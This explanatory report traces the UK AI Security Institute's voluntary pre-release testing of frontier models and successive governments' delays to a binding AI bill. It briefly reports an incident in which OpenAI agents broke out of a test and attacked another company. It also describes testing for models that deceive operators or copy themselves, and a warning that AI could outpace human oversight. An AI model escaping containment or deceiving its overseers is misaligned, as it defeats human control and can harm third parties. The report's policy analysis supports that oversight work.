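# The UK's delayed frontier AI bill and the legal basis for AI Security Institute testing

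## What is the AI Security Institute, and what would a statutory basis change?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model. AI companies, usually called labs, provide access voluntarily, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ministers have repeatedly promised a law to make such agreements binding for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early December 2026, no government had introduced such a bill.

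### Origins and place in government

The Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. Later that year Sunak said the leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. In November 2023, when he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute.

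*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, gave two reasons for creating a state body to test AI models. First, most evaluation of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The paper committed the government only to "seek" for the Institute the access that companies had already pledged to the Taskforce.

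At Bletchley, a group of governments and companies also agreed that models should be tested before and after release, with governments taking part. They treated safety as a responsibility shared by developers and those who deploy the systems, and agreed that governments should pass results to other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely. This understanding was voluntary and did not oblige a lab to hand over a particular model by a particular date. In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary. Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments were weaker on outside testing, where signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all",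 governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

The AI Security Institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. DSIT said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and it added a team on criminal misuse. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted that the announcement followed some controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in safety.

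In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT and split its work among other departments. The UK government's fact sheet on the reshuffle, *Machinery of Government changes*, says the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also contains a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which directs AI strategy across government and is unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce despite the shared name.

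The Institute is small for its job. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said it had more than 100 technical specialists. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report for the year to March that the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The 2023 paper promised to hold annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the need continued. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. Ministers have since spoken of another £500 million from the Budget, but that also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

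### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester examine a model before its release. No statute specifies what this access must involve, so the terms vary by lab and model.

In the simplest testing arrangement, the lab keeps the model on its own computers and gives testers a connection to a near-final version. They send it prompts and read the responses, without seeing the model's inner workings. Google gave outside groups this "black-box" access to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in 2024. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusal, so a lab may also supply a version with weakened safeguards. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that labs do this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Institute's American counterpart.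 Testers also benefit from documents describing the training data, the lab's deployment plans, its own test results and the protections it has added. They can use these to look for blind spots and check the lab's safety claims. The documents would also be valuable to a competitor or an attacker, so a lab has some reason to limit access to them.

Outside reviewers of frontier models have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the documented cases. In one of the longest, METR, an American non-profit evaluator, received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks.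 When the window is short, evaluators mostly have to run tests they already have rather than design new ones for the particular model.

The 2023 paper listed four subjects for testing:

- Misuse: whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a chemical or biological weapon, or run a disinformation campaign.
- Harm to society, such as manipulation, biased outputs or damage to trust in institutions.
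- The strength of the safeguards, which testers probe with automated and hand-made attacks on the whole system and with closer study of single components.
- Loss of control: whether the model can deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene.

The Institute's emphasis has moved closer to national security since 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes work on cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The Institute has built Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, which several other countries' institutes now use too.

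The Institute's results go first to people who can act on them. Its founding paper envisaged sharing findings, as appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, and said labs would be expected to respond where governments identified a risk. The public gets the least information. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reported that the Institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish only selected results, with limits on proprietary and security-sensitive material. The Institute's broader judgements sometimes become public in other ways. On 29 November 2026 it warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing how uncertain this was. He read passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day and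 had the letter published. Byrne (2026) transcribed the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

If the Institute finds a problem, it can tell the lab, brief ministers, alert partner governments and publish its findings, but it cannot delay a release. The 2023 paper said the Institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, which stay with the lab. Ministers have little more power. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told labs that could not adequately control the risks "do not release the system", but he had no frontier AI law that would let him order this.

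### Why the Institute is not a regulator

In the UK, a regulator usually enforces rules that Parliament has made or authorised. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online platform and fine it for breaking the law. The UK has left AI to existing regulators such as this, each within its own sector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says this approach has merit, but that many of these regulators lack the resources, powers or technical expertise they need, and that advanced general-purpose models may need a more centralised approach.

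The Institute has expertise but no legal powers. Its founding paper stated that it "is not a regulator", and three years later *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described it as still relying on the goodwill of the labs, a position that only legislation would change. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He was arguing for building institutions as well as passing laws. For frontier AI, the UK has created the inspectorate before passing the law.

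### Three meanings of "statutory basis"

A statutory basis is a legal basis set out in an Act of Parliament. People who want one for the Institute may mean any of three things, and a bill could deliver one without the other two.

1. The body exists in law. Ministers created the Institute, renamed it and moved it between departments without an Act, and they could merge or close it the same way. If an Act established it and set out its functions, a government that wanted to abolish it would have to go back to Parliament. This would protect the Institute from ministers. It would do nothing about the labs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, has had its own Act since 2022 and cannot make an AI company do anything.
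2. The body has powers. An Act could allow the Institute to require a model, or information about one, and could attach a penalty to refusal.
3. The labs have duties. An Act could oblige a lab to notify the government of a new model and submit it for testing before release, whether or not anyone had asked.

The second and third are easy to confuse, but they differ in practice. A power to ask for a model is useful only to someone who knows the model exists, and outsiders may not know about an unreleased one. A duty puts the burden on the lab, but it need not be owed to the Institute. Parliament could require labs to have their models tested and name another regulator to check that they had, which would leave the Institute's own position unchanged.

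*Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, names three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. Putting the Institute on a statutory footing would not by itself secure any of them. A company could still refuse it access to a model, or release one that had alarmed it. Securing access would take a legal power to obtain it or a duty on companies to provide it, and securing disclosure would take a duty to report incidents. Ensuring action would take a power to restrict or halt a release, which the committee counts as a separate gap and which a law on testing could easily leave out.

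### How a bill becomes law

The government first announces most of its major bills in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the opening of a parliamentary session. A session usually lasts about a year, though some run much longer. Ministers do not have to introduce every bill the speech announces, and they may introduce others.

A bill can start in the House of Commons or the House of Lords. First reading is a formality. At second reading members debate the principle, and in committee they go through the text clause by clause. At report stage they consider further changes, and at third reading they consider the whole bill a final time. The other House then repeats the sequence. The two Houses exchange amendments until they agree on the wording, and royal assent turns the bill into an Act. A bill that has not completed these stages by the end of the session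 is lost unless Parliament agrees to carry it over into the next.

Ministers and ordinary members can propose amendments, but an amendment has to fall within the subject of the bill. This limits how much AI policy can be added to a bill about something else. The limit applies to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill), which sets security rules for essential services. It was in the Lords in October 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could cover AI risks better.

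Acts often leave the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make later under powers the Act gives them. Parliament can normally accept or reject this legislation but cannot amend it. This approach is attractive for frontier AI because any definition of which models count will quickly become outdated. However, it means members vote on the Act without knowing exactly whom it will bind.

A select committee, a cross-party group of MPs, also examines each department's spending, administration and policy. It can take evidence, question ministers and publish recommendations, to which the government replies by convention, but it cannot make a minister introduce a bill. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons'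 *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought the labs' voluntary commitments were enough or was considering additional statutory requirements, and gave him two weeks to reply.

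## What did successive governments promise to put into law?

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government accepted that AI would eventually need legislation but declined to introduce any. Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation" of AI labs. In office, it first delayed the bill and then stopped giving a date for it. Since September 2026 it has focused on an international agreement. The most recent statement, made by Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026, does not commit him to a UK bill.

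| Date | Who | What would have become binding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sunak, Prime Minister | Nothing for the time being | The Institute started work on voluntary access |
| February 2024 | Peter Kyle, in opposition | Notice of powerful new models, safety tests and disclosure of test data | A shorter pledge in Labour's manifesto |
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | Unspecified rules for a "handful of companies" | Labour won the election in July |
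| July 2024 | King's Speech | Unspecified "requirements" on developers | No AI bill in the government's list |
| November 2024 | Kyle, technology secretary | The existing testing agreements, plus independence for the Institute | Two reported postponements in 2025 |
| November 2025 | A Lords minister, under Liz Kendall | Nothing specified, and no date | Narrower measures on deepfakes and chatbots |
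| July 2026 | A Lords minister | Nothing on frontier testing | No frontier AI bill |
| September 2026 | Burnham's government | Nothing specified, with "nothing" ruled out | A pledge to seek a global code |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham, Prime Minister | Nothing in UK law; four principles for the G20 | A summit due in November 2027 |

### Sunak's case for waiting

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He favoured innovation by default, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The Institute was meant to provide that understanding. He did not think companies should be "marking their own homework", so the state would learn to test the models before deciding on laws.

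His government was more specific in February 2024, when it replied to the consultation on its AI white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured". It did not promise a bill, but said it would consider binding rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems only if existing protections were inadequate, existing legal powers could not fill the gap, and ministers doubted that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments.

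The Financial Times reported in April 2024 that officials had begun drafting legislation on the most advanced models, which might have required companies to share their algorithms with the government and show evidence of safety testing. Sunak called an election the following month, and no bill appeared.

### Labour's promise to bind the labs

Peter Kyle made the most concrete promise of the period while he was Labour's shadow technology secretary, before the party came to power. On 4 February 2024 he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Companies doing AI research covered by the code would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Labour's plan would also require them to notify the government if they intended to build a system above a certain level of capability, and to carry out safety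 tests under independent oversight.

These were duties on the labs. But Kyle talked mainly about data and results, and he left open whether the Institute could demand a model and run its own tests on it. A company could have complied with a disclosure rule by handing over its own findings.

Labour's June 2024 manifesto reduced all this to half a sentence, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Limiting the rules to those companies ruled out anything like the European Union's AI Act, which also covers businesses that merely use AI for sensitive purposes. The pledge did not specify what the companies would have to do. It mentioned neither pre-release testing nor a legal basis for the Institute, so a fairly modest reporting law could have honoured it.

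The same sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, and the offence came into force in early 2026. The Labour government, which had a large majority, therefore legislated on one of the two pledges within its first session. That pledge had a clear target and needed only a few clauses in a bill about something else.

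In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. King's Speeches usually announce bills more directly, and the government's accompanying briefing listed about 40 bills, none of them on AI. Ministers then told Parliament that they would consult on proposals first. Consultation is a normal step before a technical bill, but the government gave no date for introducing one.

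On 6 November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, again set a date for the promised law, telling a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and called it "a good code". The bill would make such agreements legally binding. It would also turn the Institute, then a directorate inside his department, into an arm's-length body with the independence to act in the interests of British citizens.

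This was the fullest version of the promise that any minister gave while in office, because it would have both placed duties on the labs and made the Institute a separate body. Kyle's argument had also changed since February, when he was in opposition and presented the voluntary code as something to replace. He now praised the code and proposed to write it into law. The 2024 agreements left the terms of access loose, so a bill that simply copied them would have fixed those loose terms in law and required rather little of the labs.

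### From a date to no date

Keir Starmer was already more cautious by 13 January 2025, when he launched the government's plan for AI and economic growth and said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Sunak had said much the same. Starmer's statement put testing before regulation, whereas Kyle's bill would have regulated testing itself. The two can be reconciled, since a law on testing would help the government to understand the models.

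The Guardian reported the first postponement in February 2025. Ministers had intended to publish the bill before the previous Christmas, but Labour sources no longer expected it before the summer. In June the paper reported a longer delay. The bill had been a short measure for a handful of labs, but Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" one that would cover safety and copyright, which musicians, publishers and AI companies were already fighting over. This broader bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, at least a year later. Kyle left the department in September 2025 without having opened the promised consultation on frontier AI.

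Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and under her the department would not say when a bill might come. On 17 November 2025 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had twice brought forward an AI bill of his own, asked about the government's intentions. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records the minister's reply that the government did not speculate about future sessions: "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill." Governments routinely decline to reveal a King's Speech in advance, so the refusal to discuss future sessions means little. But the phrase "any such Bill" suggests the government was less committed to legislating than a year earlier, when Kyle had been describing what the bill would contain.

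Kendall's own announcements on AI concerned other matters. In October 2025 she proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. In January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of women and children, she told the Commons that the deepfake offence would come into force and that the government would ban "nudification" apps. The following month the government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Each of these measures addressed a specific harm or had a specific economic purpose. They put some new duties on AI companies, but none would have given the Institute access to models for testing before release.

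No frontier AI bill followed the King's Speech of 2026 either. Lord Holmes tried again on 4 June, with a short debate that Hansard (2026) lists as a question about "the case for a cross-sector AI regulation bill". Such a bill would be wider than the one Labour had promised, since it would cover the use of AI across the economy. Peers raised AI legislation once more on 16 July. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister answered that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" to make sure that regulation encouraged growth, and added that the Institute was giving ministers "the best understanding of model capabilities as they advance". The minister was citing the results of voluntary testing in answer to a question about legislation, although Labour had offered a law in 2024 on the grounds that voluntary testing was not enough.

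The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Starmer had been working on compulsory pre-release tests for AI models, and that the work had lapsed. If the report is right, ministers pursued the strongest form of the promise for longer than the public statements suggest. Compulsory testing would have gone beyond the disclosure that Kyle described in opposition. But the plan never reached Parliament, and a news report of unfinished work inside departments is weaker evidence than a bill or a policy paper. It does not establish that Starmer's cabinet had agreed to legislate, or that the Institute would have run the tests.

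### Burnham's first months

Burnham's government inherited Labour's manifesto and majority. Its position in September 2026 was that "nothing is off the table", which left a frontier AI bill possible but did not promise one.

The government did clearly reject a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass humans and might escape their control. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed in a bill. The government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Rejecting a ban on building a future kind of system does not rule out compulsory tests on present ones, so the refusal did not settle the manifesto pledge.

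The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, also called for legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It complained that no single body coordinated AI regulation and that developers could pass liability on to the businesses that used their systems. It wanted the law to put responsibility on whoever was best able to prevent the harm. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That is close to the approach Sunak's government took in 2023, and it leaves no regulator in charge of frontier testing.

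At Labour's conference that autumn, Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to put AI "centre stage" in 2027. He wanted a "new global code" to follow. Narayan said at the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Both remarks appear in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

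Narayan argued that a bill was unnecessary, at least on superintelligence, because Britain had in effect banned it already. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on copied material without a licence can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is that the owner sues. Developers can still train on material they own or have licensed. In the nearest thing to a test case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over training against the developer Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

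Even on Narayan's reading, the argument does not address the problem Labour had promised to deal with. A rule against training a model in Britain does not cover models that companies train in the United States and then offer to British users, which are most of the models the Institute wants to examine.

### The Institute's letter and the four principles

The next statement came from Burnham himself, prompted by the Institute's letter mentioned earlier. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him the letter on 29 November 2026, and the Institute published it as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, but at the extreme, AI could build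 more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham took the letter to his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the Prime Minister. The transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026), lists among the members present Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel, who had been pressing the government on AI. The session opened with discussion of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, which Burnham said the attackers had carried out with AI tools. He added that the National Cyber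 Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

He then set out four principles, which Byrne transcribed:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks effectively.
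- AI for good: developers aim for the greatest benefit and keep their models away from bad actors.

In his second and third principles, Burnham asked for much the same as Kyle had in February 2024, when Kyle wanted labs to disclose what they found and to test under independent oversight. Burnham went further in one respect, telling the committee that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would give them a much better view than a few weeks of sending prompts to a finished model. The list in the official announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), omits that suggestion and says only that the experts "can check" what developers are doing.

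Kyle had proposed a statute to achieve the same goal, but Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will sign at their summit in November 2027. The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind over the weekend and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

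Everything in the plan was still voluntary for the labs. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and was "offering" them the Institute's help with independent evaluation. Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the labs would follow the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, and described the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

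### Does any of this commit Burnham to a UK bill?

The only bill that the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass was the Cyber Bill. Business Quarter reported that when a member asked Burnham whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He acknowledged that the Cyber Bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, but there was no timetable for any other legislation. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) complained that "principles are not laws" and noted that the government had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to either an AI bill or an AI regulator.

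Burnham did not rule out a bill, and there is a reasonable case for seeking international rules first. The labs sell the same models in many countries, and most of the leading labs are American, so rules shared by several large economies would be harder to avoid than rules in Britain alone. He also conceded that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the 2027 summit because AI is developing so quickly.

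An international agreement cannot replace the law that Labour promised. G20 declarations are political commitments with no legal force over private companies. Even if the members agreed that independent experts should be able to check the labs, Britain would still need an Act of Parliament to compel a lab that refused. Agreement also looks hard to reach, because the G20 works by consensus and Donald Trump, whose country is a member, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham has therefore delayed the domestic bill until after a negotiation that may fail, and he has not said what he would do about the bill if it did.

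## Why did the legislation keep slipping?

Burnham passed up at least Labour's fifth chance in office to move the bill forward when he put the G20 first in November 2026. The earlier chances came in July 2024, when the King's Speech offered only to "seek" legislation; in February and June 2025, when the Guardian reported postponements; and in May 2026, when another King's Speech left the bill out. No minister has publicly explained the whole sequence, so the available evidence combines ministers' on-the-record statements, what unnamed officials and party figures told reporters, and inferences from the timing.

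Most of what the unnamed sources said about 2025 appeared first in the Guardian, and trade papers and law firms then repeated it. Several articles that give the same reason for a delay may therefore rely on the same two or three people.

### The wish to stay close to Washington

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring frontier developers to report training runs and safety tests to the US government. At the AI summit in Paris the following month, his vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

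Labour sources told the Guardian later that month that ministers were delaying the AI bill to align with the Trump administration. In *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), the law firm Lewis Silkin called this a "possible shift in policy" and doubted whether the bill would appear at all.

Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* gives two conflicting accounts of how far the bill had got. One source said there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The first account suggests that the department had not done the work, and the second that ministers chose not to use it. They could both be partly true if officials had a draft that ministers had never agreed.

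The government did not publicly admit to either reason. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said ministers were refining their proposals and would consult "in due course". The article also reported that Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. This gives ministers a motive for delay, but does not show that they acted on it.

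The Trump explanation fits early 2025 well, but it doesn't fit what happened before then. Kyle promised a bill within a year on 6 November 2024, the day after Americans elected Trump, so the prospect of a hostile White House did not stop him. Trump also cannot explain Sunak's decision to wait in 2023 or Labour's tentative wording in July 2024, because Biden was president at the time. Biden had imposed reporting duties on the labs in October 2023, which would have given a British government that wanted to copy Washington a reason to legislate.

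The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, is often linked to the delays. The two governments signed it in September 2025, after the bill's two reported postponements. Hope of a deal could have influenced ministers earlier, but there is little evidence that it did. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a February hearing, Lord Rook told Narayan of "rumours" that eagerness for the deal was drawing Britain away from other countries. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" and listed the other governments he had been meeting, but neither of them connected the deal to the bill.

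The closest a minister has come to an admission is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a transcript of evidence from July. Narayan told MPs that Britain had none of the frontier companies he was discussing, and that this "does limit the policy space that we have". He was talking about dependence on American companies, which would constrain a British minister whoever was US president.

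In November 2026 the wish to please Washington explains little. Burnham was asking for a global code that Trump had already dismissed.

### Growth and investment

Ministers have been open about prioritising growth. Labour took office promising the fastest sustained growth in the G7. It had little room to raise taxes or borrow, and AI offered a way to improve public services without doing either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, cites a Tony Blair Institute forecast of savings of up to £40 billion a year. It also quotes Kyle as saying that the companies he was supposed to regulate were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation. He thought ministers should approach them with humility and the "statecraft" they would use towards another country.

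The government's early actions were consistent with this. In October 2024 it opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technology. In January 2025 it replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans to promote growth it considered inadequate. That month it also accepted almost all 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for more computing power, investment and use of AI in public services.

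Kendall kept the same order of priorities. In December 2025, she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "My No. 1 priority is growth" (*Work of the Secretary of State*, transcript, 2025). She put reform of public services second and children's online safety and workers' skills third, and did not list frontier AI testing. When an MP asked how she would measure global leadership, she said she liked the advice to "follow the money" and pointed out that Britain had attracted more venture capital for technology that year than France, Germany and Switzerland combined.

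None of this proves that concern for growth delayed the bill, and Kendall did not say that it had. The direct link comes from the unnamed source who said ministers feared making Britain less attractive. *From Turing to Tomorrow* offers the loss of American investment only as "one possible reason" for the missing bill in 2024. But a shortage of parliamentary time cannot be the whole explanation, because ministers found time in the May 2026 programme for a bill that would loosen rules on AI. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that under this measure, the Regulating for Growth Bill, businesses could try out AI products in a controlled setting with some of the usual protections relaxed.

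It is less clear that growth required dropping the frontier bill. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, and rules for a handful of developers would not affect the businesses that use it. It also points out that Britain is a small market, so companies might withdraw products rather than meet requirements they face nowhere else. That is a good argument against an unusually demanding law, but a much weaker one against the bill Kyle described in November 2024, which would have required the testing that labs had already agreed to.

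### The copyright dispute

Developers train AI models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government consulted on four ways to handle this. It preferred a copyright exception that would allow "text and data mining", the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the owners opted out. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the backlash from the creative industries. Musicians released a silent album in protest, and the film producer Eric Fellner called the opt-out an "existential threat".

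The dispute reached Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about how organisations share and use data. Peers led by the film-maker Baroness Kidron repeatedly passed amendments requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they had used, and the Commons removed them each time. The Lords gave way in June 2025. In return, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of its four options and a wider report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026.

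Also in June 2025, the Guardian reported that the frontier bill had been postponed a second time and would now cover copyright. A government source told the paper that ministers saw the bill as a "vehicle" for settling the copyright question, and Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* repeated the remark. From then on, ministers had to settle the copyright dispute between two large industries before testing could become law.

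The row probably did further damage that nobody has documented. Almost any bill placing duties on AI developers would have let peers propose amendments about training data, so ministers had reason to expect a repeat of the fight. This is an inference from how Parliament works, and it doesn't imply that the Lords was hostile to frontier regulation, since several peers pressed hard for an AI bill.

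Copyright was still an obstacle in 2026. In March a person briefed on the government's plans told the Financial Times that the issue would be "kicked down the road". *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarised the newspaper's story, reported that officials no longer expected an AI bill in the May King's Speech. Ten days later Kendall (2026) published the report and assessment that the government was required to give Parliament. *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform* (Paterson, 2026) quoted the government as saying that it "no longer has a preferred option". The government had tied the frontier bill to a copyright solution and had now dropped the only one it had proposed.

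The evidence that copyright delayed the bill is fairly strong for June 2025 and good for May 2026, although in both cases the link to the frontier bill depends on unnamed sources. Copyright does not explain the February 2025 postponement, which the sources attributed to Washington and investment. It did not force the later postponements either, since ministers could have dealt with copyright and frontier AI separately. By the autumn of 2026, Narayan no longer treated copyright as a problem an AI bill had to solve. In the remarks Breese reported, Narayan cited existing copyright law as a reason for not having a bill.

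### New ministers and a department abolished

Three prime ministers have dealt with this legislation since 2023. Sunak called an election soon after officials had reportedly started drafting, Kyle left before opening his consultation, and Kendall lost her post when Burnham took over in July 2026. These changes probably caused some of the delay.

The effect of replacing Kyle is hard to measure, but DSIT's roadmap for digital government, promised by the summer of 2025, offers a comparison. In December, Onwurah told Kendall that one reason given for the roadmap's delay was the need to match Kendall's priorities. Kendall also blamed a busy political calendar and said she hoped to publish in January. A new minister and a busy calendar could have delayed the bill too, since they held up the roadmap for half a year.

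But Kendall also told the committee that her priorities and Kyle's were "completely in alignment", so the change of minister did not obviously change policy. Ministers' lack of knowledge explains the delay even less well. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* quotes Leo Ringer, an investor and former government adviser, as saying that ministers can take a long time to learn their subject but Narayan understood his "from day one". Narayan has been responsible for AI since September 2025, under both Starmer and Burnham.

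Starmer was in serious trouble by the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but that did not decide the AI bill's fate, because officials had been telling the Financial Times two months earlier that there would be no bill. Freshfields' *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the programme, called his future the biggest issue surrounding it after several resignations from his government. A prime minister in that position is unlikely to start a fight over technology.

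Burnham then abolished DSIT, moving science to the business department, digital government to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government. Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop (2026) argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that this came just as the department had recovered from the disruption of its creation. Dunlop warned that reorganisations use up time and money, distract officials and make it harder for them to coordinate.

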